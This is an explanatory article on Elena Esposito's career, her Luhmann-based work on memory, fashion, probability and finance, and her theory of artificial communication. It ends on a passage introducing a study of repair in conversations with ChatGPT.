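# Elena Esposito: her career, her books and her turn to the sociology of algorithms

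## How did Esposito become a sociologist in Luhmann's school?

Elena Esposito (born in Milan in 1960) is an Italian sociologist who holds chairs at Bielefeld University in Germany and at the University of Bologna. She works with the social systems theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who held that society consists of communications, not of people or their thoughts. Between 2001 and 2009 she published books on social memory, fashion, probability and finance. Most readers outside Luhmann's school know her for her later idea of artificial communication, which holds that an algorithm can be a partner in communication without understanding what it passes on. The Balzan Foundation singled out that idea in *The 2026 Balzan Prizes* (2026) when it gave her its prize for the social science of digital technology. The idea depends heavily on Luhmann's definition of communication,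 so her training is unusually relevant to it.

### From Bologna to Bielefeld

The curriculum vitae on the Università di Bologna's *Elena Esposito* page lists a laurea (the long Italian first degree) in sociology in 1983, another in philosophy in 1987, a doctorate from Bielefeld in 1990 and the habilitation there in 2001. The habilitation is a qualification beyond the doctorate that German universities have traditionally expected of candidates for professorships.

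Esposito herself calls the 1983 degree political science. In "Una cuestión de tiempo", a 2024 interview with the Chilean quarterly Estudios Públicos, she explains that sociology was not established in Italian universities at the time, so she enrolled in political science at Bologna and, within that program, chose sociology over economics, politics and history. The two labels presumably describe the same degree.

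Esposito became interested in Luhmann when Achille Ardigò, a prominent Catholic sociologist, had his students read the 1971 volume in which Luhmann debated the Frankfurt School philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas wanted a theory that could criticise society by standards its members might agree on in free discussion, and he suspected Luhmann of offering a technology for running society as it is. Ardigò sided with Habermas and expected his students to do the same, but Esposito found Habermas's theory boring. She and a group of friends, including Giancarlo Corsi, a student a couple of years older, kept reading Luhmann instead. The earliest article on her CV, from 1984, is about how sociologists could use one of Luhmann's central concepts.

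It took Esposito longer to reach Luhmann himself. Italian scholars had translated some of his work, but haphazardly, and she concluded that she would have to learn German. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) gave Italy only about five scholarships a year across all subjects. She applied more than once, and in the meantime she earned her living as an interpreter and completed her philosophy degree.

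Esposito's supervisor in philosophy was Umberto Eco, the semiotician and novelist. She worked on logic and the philosophy of language, which Eco also knew well, rather than on semiotics. He became curious about Luhmann through her, but told her he was too old to study the theory as it deserved. She later compared the two men as readers of texts. In *Limits of interpretation, closure of communication* (2013), she remembers the 1980s as a time when disciplines exchanged ideas more openly than they did afterwards, and suspects that this was partly because the theories were stronger.

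Esposito learned German in Berlin, at a language school that young people ran in a squatted house in Kreuzberg, and moved to Bielefeld at the end of 1986, before finishing her philosophy degree. She planned a doctorate only later. Luhmann taught twice a week from seven to nine in the evening, sometimes to as few as eight people. She estimates that formal presentation took up about a fifth of the time and discussion the rest. The participants were doctoral students from sociology and literary studies, several foreigners and an assertive specialist in animal behaviour. Researchers from Bielefeld's institute for the study of science joined in while Luhmann was writing his book on science.

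Esposito says in *Systems Theory and Algorithmic Futures* (2021), a conversation published with Sold and Zimmermann, that as far as she knows she was the only woman who took a doctorate with Luhmann. She recalls no disadvantage from this in Germany. Italy was harder, because academic careers there depended on personal patronage and her mentor was outside the system.

### What Luhmann meant by communication

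Suppose Paul tells his neighbour Anna that her light was on late last night. According to Luhmann, Paul's thought stays in his head and Anna forms one of her own, which may differ a good deal from his. Luhmann therefore rejected the everyday view that a speaker puts a thought into words and passes it to the listener.

Luhmann instead defined communication as an event with three components. Information is what Paul chooses to report, in this case Anna's lit window rather than the weather or the broken lift. Utterance is his act of reporting it, at this moment and in this tone, when he could have nodded and walked past. Understanding occurs when Anna distinguishes what Paul reports from the fact that he is reporting it. If she had only noticed that he looked tired, she would have learned something about him, but the two would not have communicated.

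Understanding in this sense can be mistaken. Paul may be worried about Anna, and she may hear a complaint, but the communication is complete once she has drawn information from his remark. When she answers that she will close the shutters, Paul can see how she understood him and correct her. She does not have to agree with him either. She can understand a complaint and still leave the light on again tonight. Whether communication has happened therefore depends on the receiver, and nobody has to check whether two people ended up with the same thought.

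On this account, society is the whole web of such remarks and answers, each responding to an earlier one. In her conversation with Sold and Zimmermann, Esposito sums this up by saying that society consists of what connects people, and that the people themselves are outside it. She adds that this definition made Luhmann unpopular for a long time.

The idea still attracts objections. Luhmann had borrowed the term autopoiesis, a system's production of itself out of its own elements, from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Maturana objected that although cells may reproduce themselves, communications are produced by people. Luhmann agreed that communication requires bodies and minds, but his claim was about what can count as part of it. For example, Paul may have noticed the window because he sleeps badly, but Anna can't reply to that unless he tells her. This answers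 the charge that Luhmann forgot about people, but it does less to answer the complaint that he assumed social systems are self-contained and never demonstrated it. Someone can accept his three-part definition of communication without settling that dispute.

Before Paul spoke, Anna would have greeted him if he seemed friendly, and he would have greeted her if she did. Each person's behaviour depended on what the other might do, and nothing settled in advance what either would do. Luhmann called this double contingency. Something is contingent if it could have been otherwise, and Anna and Paul both knew that this was true of what each of them did on the stairs. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, with whom Luhmann had studied at Harvard, thought that shared norms resolved the deadlock. Luhmann thought that almost any first move would do, since even a cough gives the other person something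 to respond to, and expectations build up from there. Double contingency also explains why Paul's remark tells Anna something about him, since he could have kept quiet. Esposito wrote the chapter on the concept for a 2013 German volume on *Soziale Systeme*, Luhmann's main theoretical book of 1984.

The last concept is second-order observation. For Luhmann, to observe is to draw a distinction and mark one side of it. Paul looked at a window and marked it as lit rather than dark, at an hour he considers late rather than decent. When Anna wonders why he keeps track of such things, she is observing how he observes, which is second-order observation. She can see that he sorts his neighbours by bedtime, which he could not see while he was looking. Esposito describes this as a blind spot, which every observer has and which is typically the observer's own perspective. Anna has one too, and if she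 tries to observe it while using it, she runs into a paradox.

Sociologists are always in that position, because they describe a society that includes their own descriptions. Esposito told Sold and Zimmermann that one can work around this paradox or face it, but not solve it. She disagrees with the Frankfurt School for the same reason, since in her view its members examine everyone's standpoint but tend to leave out their own. She argues that systems theorists can also be critical, provided they expect someone else to observe them in turn.

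### The thesis and the glossary

Esposito's dissertation was titled "Die Operation der Beobachtung" (the operation of observation), according to *Elena Esposito* (2014), a profile by IKKM, a research institute in Weimar where she was a fellow. Franco Angeli in Milan published the dissertation in Italian in 1992 as *L'operazione di osservazione*, and in 1993 it won the Lelli Award for the best sociology thesis.

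The title joins two terms that Luhmann distinguished. An operation is an event by which a system continues, such as one remark following another, and an observation is the use of a distinction. Paul's remark is an observation because it sorts hours into late and decent. It is also an operation, an event on the stairs that Anna can then observe.

This double character matters for constructivism, the position that observers build what they know with their own distinctions instead of copying a finished world. If observing is itself an event in the world, one can study observers like anything else, asking which distinctions they use and what follows from them. Constructivism then need not mean that "anything goes". Luhmann rejected that reading on related grounds, because a theorist may start more or less anywhere, but each choice narrows the next ones.

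Esposito's other papers from those years are mostly about closely related problems. One from 1990 treats paradoxes as distinctions between distinctions. Two from 1993 appeared in German volumes on the British mathematician George Spencer-Brown, whose calculus begins with the instruction to draw a distinction and from whom Luhmann took his concept of observation. A 1992 article on tourism differs from the rest because it applies the idea of observing other people's observations to an ordinary leisure activity, and it is perhaps the most revealing in light of her later books.

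Esposito made her name among students of Luhmann with a glossary of his theory, which she wrote with Corsi and Claudio Baraldi as a working tool for students at the University of Urbino. In 1987 the three had already published a study of Luhmann's account of how ideas evolve. Her CV dates the Urbino version of the glossary to 1990, but the English edition, *Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021), dates it to 1989. Luhmann signed his foreword in November 1989, so the book may have been finished that year and printed the next. Angeli published a new Italian version in 1995, followed by translations into Spanish (1996), German (1997), Japanese (2013) and English.

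Baraldi and colleagues explain in their introduction that they wrote a glossary because Luhmann's concepts define one another in a circle. Explaining meaning requires complexity, complexity leads to selection and contingency, and these presuppose meaning again. Each of his books also assumes knowledge of the others, so a new reader can't fully follow any one of them alone. Alphabetical entries with cross-references let that reader start anywhere and follow the links, and the glossary includes seven suggested routes for people who want some guidance. Luhmann approved of the format. He wrote in the foreword that the theory has the form of a network, which an ordinary monograph has to force into a line. He compared taking the theory apart into keywords to bringing something that had grown naturally into a genetics laboratory to find out what other combinations were possible.

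The English edition has 65 entries, from the art system to world society. For this edition, the authors added concepts that had gained importance, such as protest and mass media, and rewrote entries that were too closely tied to the debates of the 1980s. They did not simplify the theory, and a newcomer may well find the book difficult. Esposito herself hated Luhmann when she began reading him, and she thinks the theory becomes useful only once a reader has passed a rather high threshold. That is a lot to expect of people who could learn to apply the work of Erving Goffman, the American sociologist of face-to-face encounters, within a week. According to her interview with Estudios Públicos, some journals will not consider articles based on systems theory.

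### Posts in Italy and Germany

After her doctorate, Luhmann advised her to look for a post in her own language and to come back if she found nothing within a reasonable time. While looking, she worked as a consultant for a computer company that specialised in video games. The man she worked with forbade her to learn programming because it would make her useless to them. Her job was to watch what the programmers did and discuss its general framework with them. She says the experience has been very instructive for her present work.

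She taught at Bologna's Forlì campus in 1991–92 and became assistant professor at Urbino in 1993. In 2000 she moved to the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, where she became associate professor in 2001, the year of her habilitation, and stayed until 2019. Throughout these years, her scholarly life was largely in the German-speaking world. She held a Humboldt fellowship in Berlin in 1998–99 and a visiting professorship in Vienna soon after, and was regularly invited to lecture. She also translated Luhmann into Italian, according to Monoskop's *Elena Esposito*, and in 2009 she received the Ladislao Mittner Award for services to German-Italian dialogue.

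Esposito was editor in chief of the Italian journal *Teoria sociologica* from 1992 to 1995 and an editor of *Soziale Systeme*, the German journal of systems theory, from 2000 to 2006. Since 2014 she has been editor in chief of *Sociologica*, an international journal based at Bologna.

Esposito says she did not go to Bielefeld for about fifteen years. Then the university invited her to its Niklas Luhmann visiting chair for 2015–16, and after two months the rector offered her a permanent one. She did not want to move to Germany altogether, so they agreed on half a post in Bielefeld, from 2016, and half in Reggio Emilia. The chair is called "Sociology and its Interdisciplinary Network", which she considers an apt description of her work. Some of Luhmann's followers have developed theories that differ somewhat from his, and a group in Bielefeld edits and interprets the work he left behind. Esposito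 places herself in neither group. She applies his theory to problems that interest her and borrows from other disciplines, and she has little patience with papers in which someone corrects Luhmann on some point without explaining the purpose.

A large grant from the European Research Council then allowed her to move from Reggio Emilia back to Bologna, where she began. Her CV dates her full professorship there from 2019, but *Elena Esposito*, her page on the site of Academia Europaea, the European academy that elected her in 2020, lists her as associate professor in 2019 and full professor from 2020. Some profile sites wrongly name Milan as her university; she was born there, but her Italian chair is in Bologna.

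## What do her books on memory, fashion, probability and finance argue?

The four books that Esposito published between 2001 and 2009 cover different subjects, from what a society keeps of its past in the first to how traders buy and sell its future in the last. All four address the same difficulty, which is that people in a modern society know that most of what they rely on could have been otherwise, but have to rely on it anyway.

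### Memory and forgetting

Esposito published *La memoria sociale* (social memory) in Italy in 2001. She extended it for the 2002 German edition and gave it a title closer to its argument, *Soziales Vergessen* (social forgetting). Jan Assmann, an Egyptologist best known for his theory of cultural memory, wrote the afterword.

Esposito asks what it could mean for a society, as distinct from the people in it, to remember something. The usual answer comes from the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who described collective memory as what the members of a group remember in common, with the help of places, monuments and rituals. In *Olvido social* (2018), the Spanish version of a summary she wrote for a 2008 handbook, Esposito objects that such memories are still in individual minds. If society consists of communications, its memory has to be in those communications too. She leaves the study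 of collective memory to social psychology, and argues that social memory gets stronger as collective memory gets weaker.

She then turns to Luhmann's idea that the main function of memory is to forget, though most people think of it as a store that works better the more it holds. Luhmann thought a system that kept every detail would soon have no room for anything new. It therefore forgets nearly everything, and only occasionally holds back the forgetting so that it can recognise something again. Esposito's example is the word "chair". No two chairs are the same, but anyone who knows the word forgets their differences and treats each new one as another chair. Remembering and forgetting happen together here, and a society can become better at both at once.

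Forgetting also has to go unnoticed. Umberto Eco, her former supervisor, had pointed out that an art of forgetting would defeat itself, since its users would have to remember to forget. People who try to forget usually end up with more memories. Esposito avoids this problem with an idea from the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who compared memory to a computing device. On this view, memory holds procedures that produce information anew when someone needs it, and each reconstruction of the past depends on the future a system projects at the time.

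The historical part of the argument concerns media. Two people talking can say "yesterday" or "your nephew" and be understood because they share a situation, but a writer has to explain such references to readers who don't. Yet for centuries people used writing mainly to support speech. Orators still trained their memories by imagining a building and placing ideas in its rooms, often with a macabre or sensual image attached.

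Esposito argues that the real break came with print. Authors now wrote for strangers, and people no longer had to know certain things in order to communicate, as long as the information was available in some book or newspaper. Most of us know little by heart, but we can talk about far more subjects than our ancestors could. The mass media took this further by supplying topics without prescribing opinions. We can assume that a stranger on a train has heard about an election without assuming anything about her vote. The last step in Esposito's account is the computer, with which the network replaces the archive as the model of memory. She returned to this subject in her later work on the web.

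The theory explains well how a society can remember things that hardly anyone in it knows. It seems less useful for understanding commemorations, or governments that want their citizens to forget a massacre, though many readers would expect a book on social memory to cover both.

### Fashion

Print also rewarded novelty, the starting point of *Die Verbindlichkeit des Vorübergehenden* (the binding force of the transitory, 2004). According to Monoskop, this book made Esposito known outside specialist circles. It is about why people follow a rule they know will soon expire.

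Her answer draws on Georg Simmel, the German sociologist who wrote a classic essay on fashion in the early twentieth century and called fashion "abstract". In *Is Modest Fashion Modest?* (2020), Esposito follows him in arguing that a fashion needs no reason, and that people don't follow it for any reason it happens to have. A fashion is defined by being temporary. A wide lapel doesn't have to be more beautiful or practical than a narrow one, and nobody needs to believe that it will still look right in five years. People can count only on another fashion following, so knowing that a fashion is temporary doesn't weaken it.

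A second paradox, in how people relate to each other, is that they try to be original by dressing like others. This makes sense if one thinks of it as second-order observation. People can be original only in the eyes of others, so they have to know what others expect, and they can learn this from fashion. Fashion also gives them something to depart from slightly. Even someone who refuses to take part is responding to it. Jean de La Bruyère, one of the seventeenth-century moralists on whom Esposito draws, thought it as weak to flee fashion as to affect it.

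Modest fashion is a good test of the theory. Many women cover their hair or limbs for religious reasons, and designers now sell collections for them. Fashion has to change from season to season, but the religious reasons for dressing modestly are not supposed to. Esposito asks whether modest clothes can become fashionable and remain modest, and whether the sacrifice is worth it, but she leaves both questions open. Her theory does imply that the two motives will eventually lead to different choices, because a woman who dresses modestly out of conviction will continue to do so after the collections change.

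### Probability and the novel

In *Die Fiktion der wahrscheinlichen Realität* (the fiction of probable reality, 2007), a 128-page essay, Esposito argues that probability theory and the modern novel emerged around the same time for a reason. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat laid the foundations of probability theory in the second half of the seventeenth century, and Madame de Lafayette published *La Princesse de Clèves*, often called the first modern French novel, in 1678. Europeans of the Baroque period had lost their confidence that appearances matched what lay behind them, and in her view both inventions helped them cope without it.

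A novel describes a world that its readers know is invented, but that is coherent and lifelike enough to compare with their own. Readers took a long time to get used to descriptions that were neither true nor lies. Once they had, they could look at their own lives from outside and see that things might have gone differently. Esposito argues that probability theory does something similar for the future by giving an orderly description of events that nobody can know.

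Esposito thinks we handle novels better than probability. We teach children not to confuse stories with life, as Don Quixote did, but we don't consider people naive when they call something objectively probable. She follows the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a probability is a person's degree of belief and doesn't exist in the world. Her main target is economics. In *Entscheidung als notwendige Fiktion*, Priddat (2017) summarises her charge that economists use probability theory to produce certainty, when it was meant for calculating uncertainty.

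The book devotes a chapter to a distinction Esposito has used ever since, between the present future and future presents. The present future is the future as people imagine and use it today, while future presents are the situations that will in fact arrive. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow, that figure belongs to the present future. It may be an excellent reason to take an umbrella, but tomorrow it will either rain or stay dry. Esposito calls probabilities fictions in roughly this sense, because they can be well made and useful without describing any situation that will actually occur.

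Esposito gives the example of a hungry restaurant guest who orders half a chicken and gets an empty plate, while his neighbour gets a whole chicken. Statistically, each of them has half a chicken, but this is unlikely to console the guest, who has nothing to eat.

In his review *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity", 2007), the literary scholar Carlos Spoerhase argued that the idea deserved a proper history, which Esposito had not written. He objected that she hardly discusses any passages from novels, and that she repeatedly infers that things served the same function because they happened at the same time, remarking that this can't have been an accident. He also accused her of ignoring twenty years of research and of relying on de Finetti without considering rival interpretations of probability, such as the view that it measures how often events occur. Finally, he asked why the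 fact that predictions can fail should make the calculus a fiction, since a one-in-two chance of getting a chicken has never meant that anyone should expect half a chicken.

The historical objection is strong, because two dates and a shared mood are weak evidence for a common origin. Spoerhase is a little unfair about the chicken. Esposito's example is about an average, and it does show that a correct statistic about a group may describe nobody in it. But he is right that this does not make probability a fiction, and that Esposito often conflates the theory with people's misuse of it. Her best reply came later, when she argued that a calculated future can change the real one. Esposito's *Predicted Uncertainty* (2018) argues that the models used in finance leave out this effect.

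### Money, credit and derivatives

In *The Future of Futures* (2011), first published in Italian as *Il futuro dei futures* (2009), Esposito argues that financial markets sell time. The title plays on futures contracts, in which two parties agree today on the price of a later sale.

The argument begins with ordinary money. If people only had to exchange the goods in front of them, barter might be enough. But they also worry about needs they can't yet name. Money helps because it isn't tied to any particular good or date, so people with savings can wait to see what they need. Esposito's *The time of money in finance and US society* (2018) takes this point from the economists John Maynard Keynes and G.L.S. Shackle, and adds that it explains why nobody ever has enough money, since possible future needs have no limit.

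Credit goes a step further by letting a borrower commit part of her future income and spend it now. If she spends it well, she may create a future that would not otherwise have existed. Medieval critics of lending recognized this when they complained that the lender was selling time, which belonged to God.

Derivatives are contracts whose price depends on something else, called the underlying, such as the price of pigs, the wheat harvest or the amount of snow at a ski resort. Most end without any goods being delivered. In *Las estructuras de la incertidumbre* (2020), the Spanish translation of a 2013 article, Esposito argues that the parties trade exposure to a risk, and that the good itself has become irrelevant. In her account, they trade on the difference between the present future (the future as it looks now) and the future presents (what will actually come about). A derivative lets them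 act on the future now while keeping some freedom to decide differently later.

An option shows what this means. The numbers that follow are an illustration and not Esposito's own. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike. Let the share cost 100 today, let the strike also be 100, and let the option run for one year, with no interest and no dividends. The standard pricing formula, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, then shrinks to

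price = 100 × (2N(σ/2) − 1)

Here σ is the volatility, a measure of how widely the share's returns vary over a year. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At 20 percent volatility, N(0.1) is 0.53983 and the option costs about 7.97. At 40 percent, N(0.2) is 0.57926 and the option costs about 15.85.

The formula does not depend on a forecast of whether the share will rise. Under these conditions the opposite contract, a put option to sell at 100, costs the same. Larger swings make both options more valuable, because the holder gains from a big move in the right direction and otherwise loses no more than the price of the option. The share's expected direction does not affect that price because a trader can reproduce the option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding of the share. Neuberger, in *The Black-Scholes paper*, considers this the original paper's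 real contribution, and he notes that the payoff can be reproduced exactly only if the trader knows how much the share price will vary.

Traders can look up the share price, the strike and the date, but nobody knows what the volatility will be over the coming year. Traders therefore often run the formula backwards. If the option sells for 15.85, they conclude that the market expects a volatility of 40 percent. Someone who bought it at 7.97 the day before has nearly doubled her money, even if the share hasn't moved. She bought, and could now sell, the market's present uncertainty about the future, which is very close to what Esposito means by trading the present future.

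The example also shows where she overstates her case. On its last day the option pays whatever the share is worth above 100, and nothing if the share is below that. The share may be irrelevant to a trader who sells the option before then, but somebody will hold it when the future present arrives, and their payout will depend on the share price.

### How the traded future changes the real one

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that option prices did not fit the Black-Scholes formula particularly well at first. Black and Scholes admitted that its assumptions were unrealistic. Traders adopted it all the same, and prices moved towards those it predicted. MacKenzie calls this performativity, meaning that a theory helps bring about the reality it describes. Using a theory can also make it less accurate. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, failed in 1998, and MacKenzie argues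 that this was because its success had led so many others to copy its trades that its calculations no longer held.

Esposito asks why one effect turns into the other, and thinks MacKenzie's theory can't explain this as long as it deals mainly with economic models. She extends the idea to every transaction. Each trader watches what the others expect and tries to do something they have not anticipated, so a widely shared forecast gives somebody a reason to act against it. What people do today affects future presents without determining them. Her account makes reversals less surprising, but it can't be used to predict when the next one will happen.

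Her reading of the financial crisis of 2007–08 follows from this. Banks had bundled mortgages and other debts into securities and sold the expected repayments to investors, who often sold them on. Each sale relied on future income that someone else had already used. The models that priced these risks treated the possible futures as unaffected by the bets people made on them. The publisher's summary of *The Future of Futures* gives her conclusion as "many futures, but no open future available". People had made so many commitments about the coming years that they had little room to adjust when things turned out differently. Hedging made this worse because a contract that protects one bank gives speculators something else to bet on, which makes the market as a whole riskier.

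Governments faced the same circular problem when they tried to help. Support for a bank can look like proof that it is weak, and banks that expect a rescue take more risks. Esposito's *Temporal Markets* (2016) traces the expectation of rescue to Alan Greenspan's years at the US Federal Reserve, which put money into the markets after the 1987 crash and later ones, until investors counted on it.

This argument is more convincing as an explanation of why risk models failed to contain the crisis than of why the crisis began with American mortgages. Reckless lending and thin capital reserves would presumably have done a lot of damage even if everyone had had a subtler idea of time.

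After the crisis, Esposito saw the opposite problem. People saved, put off purchases and would not commit themselves to any future. She therefore took an interest in quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money and buys financial assets with it. In January 2015 the European Central Bank announced that it would spend 60 billion euros a month in this way. Esposito liked that the bank acted as one investor among others and adjusted its policy as it went along. For example, when commercial banks deposited the new money instead of lending it, the central bank raised the fee for doing so. Her explanation of why the policy worked better in the United States is weaker. She suggests that Americans start from the future and work back to the present, and her evidence includes the number of New York subway advertisements for schools and investments.

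### Philosophers on the finance book

The finance book has drawn some criticism from philosophers. Husbands (2020), in *Esposito's temporality of finance*, defends Esposito's claim that derivative markets trade time, but says that it depends on two controversial premises: that markets generate the time relations they deal in, and that these relations remain open to revision. Options fit the second premise well, since an option's price can double before anything has happened to the underlying share.

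*Passive nihilism and ontotheology* (2021), a reply to Husbands, makes a more basic objection to both of them. It argues that they treat the world as a single domain that contains everything, although they claim not to. Esposito answers part of this objection in her work on memory, where she insists that each system has its own world, which depends on what that system can remember and process, and that no observer stands outside. But she also says that every observer belongs to the world it observes, and a critic could fairly ask which world that is.

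In *The time that money requires*, Muniesa and Doganova (2020) find that studies of finance tend either to explain how investors cope with an uncertain future or to accuse finance of abolishing the future for the sake of the present, and they consider both approaches problematic. Esposito does some of both. She describes the unknown future as a resource that money lets people use, and then describes a crisis in which they had used it up. Her short text *Open Future* suggests how she would connect the two. Plans are worth making even though they fail, because people who had a plan can learn from how it failed. On that view, the bankers' mistake before 2008 was to treat their calculations as a substitute for being surprised.

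## Why did she turn to algorithms, and what does she mean by artificial communication?

Esposito had been writing about computers for more than twenty years before her work on algorithms made her widely known. Her Università di Bologna *Curriculum vitae* lists a 1993 article titled "Der Computer als Medium und Maschine" (the computer as medium and machine), and papers from the rest of that decade on virtuality, interactive media and the risks of computing. It lists few such titles between 2003 and 2012, when she wrote mostly about fashion, probability and finance. She returned to the subject in 2013 with essays on digital prophecy and on the web as a form of memory, and in December 2015 she made it the topic of her inaugural lecture as visiting professor in Bielefeld.

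### What she thought of computers before 2017

Harth and Lorenz (2017) review her early texts in *„Hello World“*. In 1993 Esposito argued that a computer is both a medium and a machine, because it spreads the material people put into it and also changes it. When Paul told Anna about her light, he knew what he had told her. If he had typed it into a database instead, and Anna had later looked up a chart of when people on her street go to bed, he could not have known what she would read. By 2000 Esposito was writing that computers can produce texts that are communication even though they have no identifiable human author. In 2001 she described computers as the first machines built to produce surprises.

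Even so, Harth and Lorenz count her 2001 article among those in which systems theorists refused to treat the computer as a participant in communication because it does not understand anything. They suspect these theorists of assuming, without saying so, that only humans can communicate. Luhmann had defined society without people, but his followers then required participants to have something like a human mind.

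If this reading of her work is correct, Esposito's conclusion changed more than her subject did. In 2001 she thought computers could not take part in communication because they lacked understanding, but by 2017 she was using that same lack to explain why they had become so good at it.

Esposito turned to algorithms partly because computers, once isolated, were now connected to a web full of material that users produced for one another. She was also dissatisfied with her own discipline. In *Artificial Communication?*, Esposito (2017) complains that sociologists tend to write about privacy or job losses once a technology is in place, while the engineers who design it take the individual mind as their model.

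Systems theory also gave her existing concepts for the subject. When Esposito and colleagues discussed whether the digital realm is a part of society in its own right, like law or the economy, she preferred to see it as a new medium of communication, like writing and print before it, because it affects every part of society. Marchesi examines the other possibility, that computer systems form an autonomous social system, and compares Esposito's position with those of other systems theorists.

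She also found a precedent in Luhmann. In 2017 she wrote that he had not worked specifically on communication with algorithms, but in *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966* (2023), which goes back to a talk from December 2017, she argues from his 1966 book on law and automation in public administration that he knew a surprising amount about them. Luhmann, who had trained as a lawyer and worked as a civil servant, saw that legal rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this" suit a computer well, since the clerk who applies them isn't supposed to add anything of his own either. Programmers could have worked out the answers of such an algorithm themselves, whereas Esposito's own theory is about algorithms whose answers nobody could have worked out in advance.

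### What makes something a partner

Esposito starts from Luhmann's view that communication depends on what the receiver draws from it, not on what the sender was thinking. She gives the example of a man who waves away a fly while someone watching thinks he is saying goodbye. If the watcher responds, communication has taken place, although the man meant nothing by his gesture. Critics might also mistake a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale for one of his poems and write articles about it. In both cases the supposed sender is a person who was thinking about something else. Esposito asks whether the sender could also be something that does not think at all.

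Esposito counts something as a communication partner only if its answer could have been different and responds to what this particular person asked. Luhmann called this condition double contingency, in which each side acts according to what the other might do. A watch is informative but isn't a partner, because all working watches show the same time, and if one surprised us we would assume it was broken rather than wonder what it meant. An algorithm has no contingency of its own, because it follows instructions, so the contingency has to come from somewhere else.

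One source of contingency is the user. Drawing on Sherry Turkle's studies of children and elderly people with robotic pets, Esposito argues that the users project their own moods and meanings onto the toy, which reacts just enough to make this easy. Luhmann's card index was a more sophisticated case. He had filed notes in it for decades, with so many cross-references that a query could turn up connections he had never written down, and he published an essay about communicating with it. Esposito calls this virtual contingency, by analogy with the virtual image in a mirror. People may learn something from seeing themselves at an unfamiliar angle in a mirror, but they aren't encountering another person.

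The other source is other people, because a learning algorithm on the web works with the traces that millions of users leave when they link, click or buy. When someone asks it a question, it reworks what others have done into an answer to that question. Esposito compares this to a mirror in which users see everyone but themselves, and calls it virtual double contingency. She calls the whole arrangement artificial communication because the user communicates with something a person built, but not with that person.

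In *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes* (2021), Esposito explains how a machine that only follows instructions can surprise people. She uses the concept of the non-trivial machine from Heinz von Foerster, whose ideas she had also used in her theory of memory. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input, but in a non-trivial machine each input also changes the internal state, and the next output depends on that state. Someone who presses the same button twice may get two different results and be unable to work out the rule from outside, even though an engineer has fixed every step. Learning algorithms are non-trivial machines, so one can explain why they surprise people without assuming that they have a will.

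Esposito's best-known claim is that engineers succeeded because they stopped trying to reproduce human intelligence. She takes a comparison from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who noted that people learned to fly only after they stopped building machines with flapping wings. Translation programs likewise improved when their designers stopped relying on theories of language, and they now translate Chinese although neither the programs nor their programmers know the language. She argues that such programs reproduce communication, so "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name for them.

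### A web search, step by step

Her main case is PageRank, the method with which Larry Page and Sergey Brin built Google in the late 1990s. Competing search engines relied on experts to organise the web. Page and Brin ranked a page by the links that pointed to it, and gave a link more weight if it came from a page that itself ranked highly. The definition is circular, but it has a solution. In simplified form, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and its own score is the sum of what it receives:

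score(p) = Σ score(q) / links(q)

The sum runs over all pages q that link to p, and links(q) is the number of links on page q.

Imagine a web of three pages. A newspaper links to a blog and to a bakery, the blog links to the bakery, and the bakery links back to the newspaper. The newspaper then has the same score as the bakery, the blog has half the newspaper's score, and the bakery has the other half plus everything the blog passes on. If the scores have to add up to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for the newspaper, 0.2 for the blog and 0.4 for the bakery. The newspaper and the blog have one incoming link each, but the newspaper scores twice as high, because the bakery passes on its whole score while the newspaper splits its own in two. (The full method also assumes that readers occasionally jump to a random page, which keeps scores from getting stuck in closed loops.)

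This calculation doesn't depend on what the three pages contain. Google later took content into account, again by relying on users. If many people link to the bakery's page with the words "rye bread", the system treats the page as being about rye bread. Each user's clicks, reading times and reworded queries also slightly change what later users find.

Esposito argues that we can attribute the resulting answer only to the algorithm. The baker and the journalist had reasons for the links they added but could not know how Google would use them. The algorithm had no intentions, and the list of results did not exist until somebody searched.

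This describes early web search well. But the people who made the links had usually read the pages, so Google still relied on their understanding. Esposito accepts this, and calls such algorithms parasitic for that reason. PageRank also fits her argument unusually well. Google has since added a database of how people, places and things are related, and since 2019 it has used language models to interpret the wording of queries. In July 2024, Esposito and Ole Pütz, a sociologist at Bielefeld, gave a talk in Amsterdam on AI-powered search engines.

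### Lists, forgetting and the book

Esposito published two more articles in 2017 that extend the idea. One compares lists in ancient and digital cultures. A list can put things in order without anyone explaining how they belong together, which suits machines that don't process meaning. In her account, the web works from lists and uses them to produce more lists.

The other article is about the right to be forgotten. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask Google to remove certain links from the results for their name. In her earlier work on memory, Esposito had argued that deliberately trying to forget something draws attention to it. The Spaniard who won the 2014 case, for example, is now known mainly for the debts he wanted people to forget. She suggests that algorithms could help people forget by adding information instead of deleting it. If software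 produces masses of irrelevant pages about someone, the embarrassing one becomes hard to find, and the software doesn't need to keep a record of what it is hiding. This is an ingenious way around the paradox, but companies could also use it to hide damaging information.

Both articles became chapters of *Artificial Communication* (Esposito, 2022), with the article on contingency as the opening chapter. In 2017 Esposito had left open whether interaction with an algorithm is really communication, and said that it mattered more to describe the interaction adequately. The opening chapter still has a question mark in its title, though the book's title has none. The book also covers visualisation, digital profiling and recommendations. In a chapter on photographs, Esposito argues that people now seem to use them more to escape the present than to preserve a memory of it.

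### Repairing a conversation with ChatGPT

The book came out a few months before ChatGPT, which seemed to confirm that many people would talk to a machine without caring much whether it understood them. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) examine the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They use the concept of repair from conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk to each other. Repair is how speakers deal with problems in hearing or understanding. In one common form, a reply reveals a misunderstanding and the first speaker corrects it. Pütz and Esposito wrote the user's side of three conversations themselves to see whether the chatbot would start a repair and how it would respond to one.

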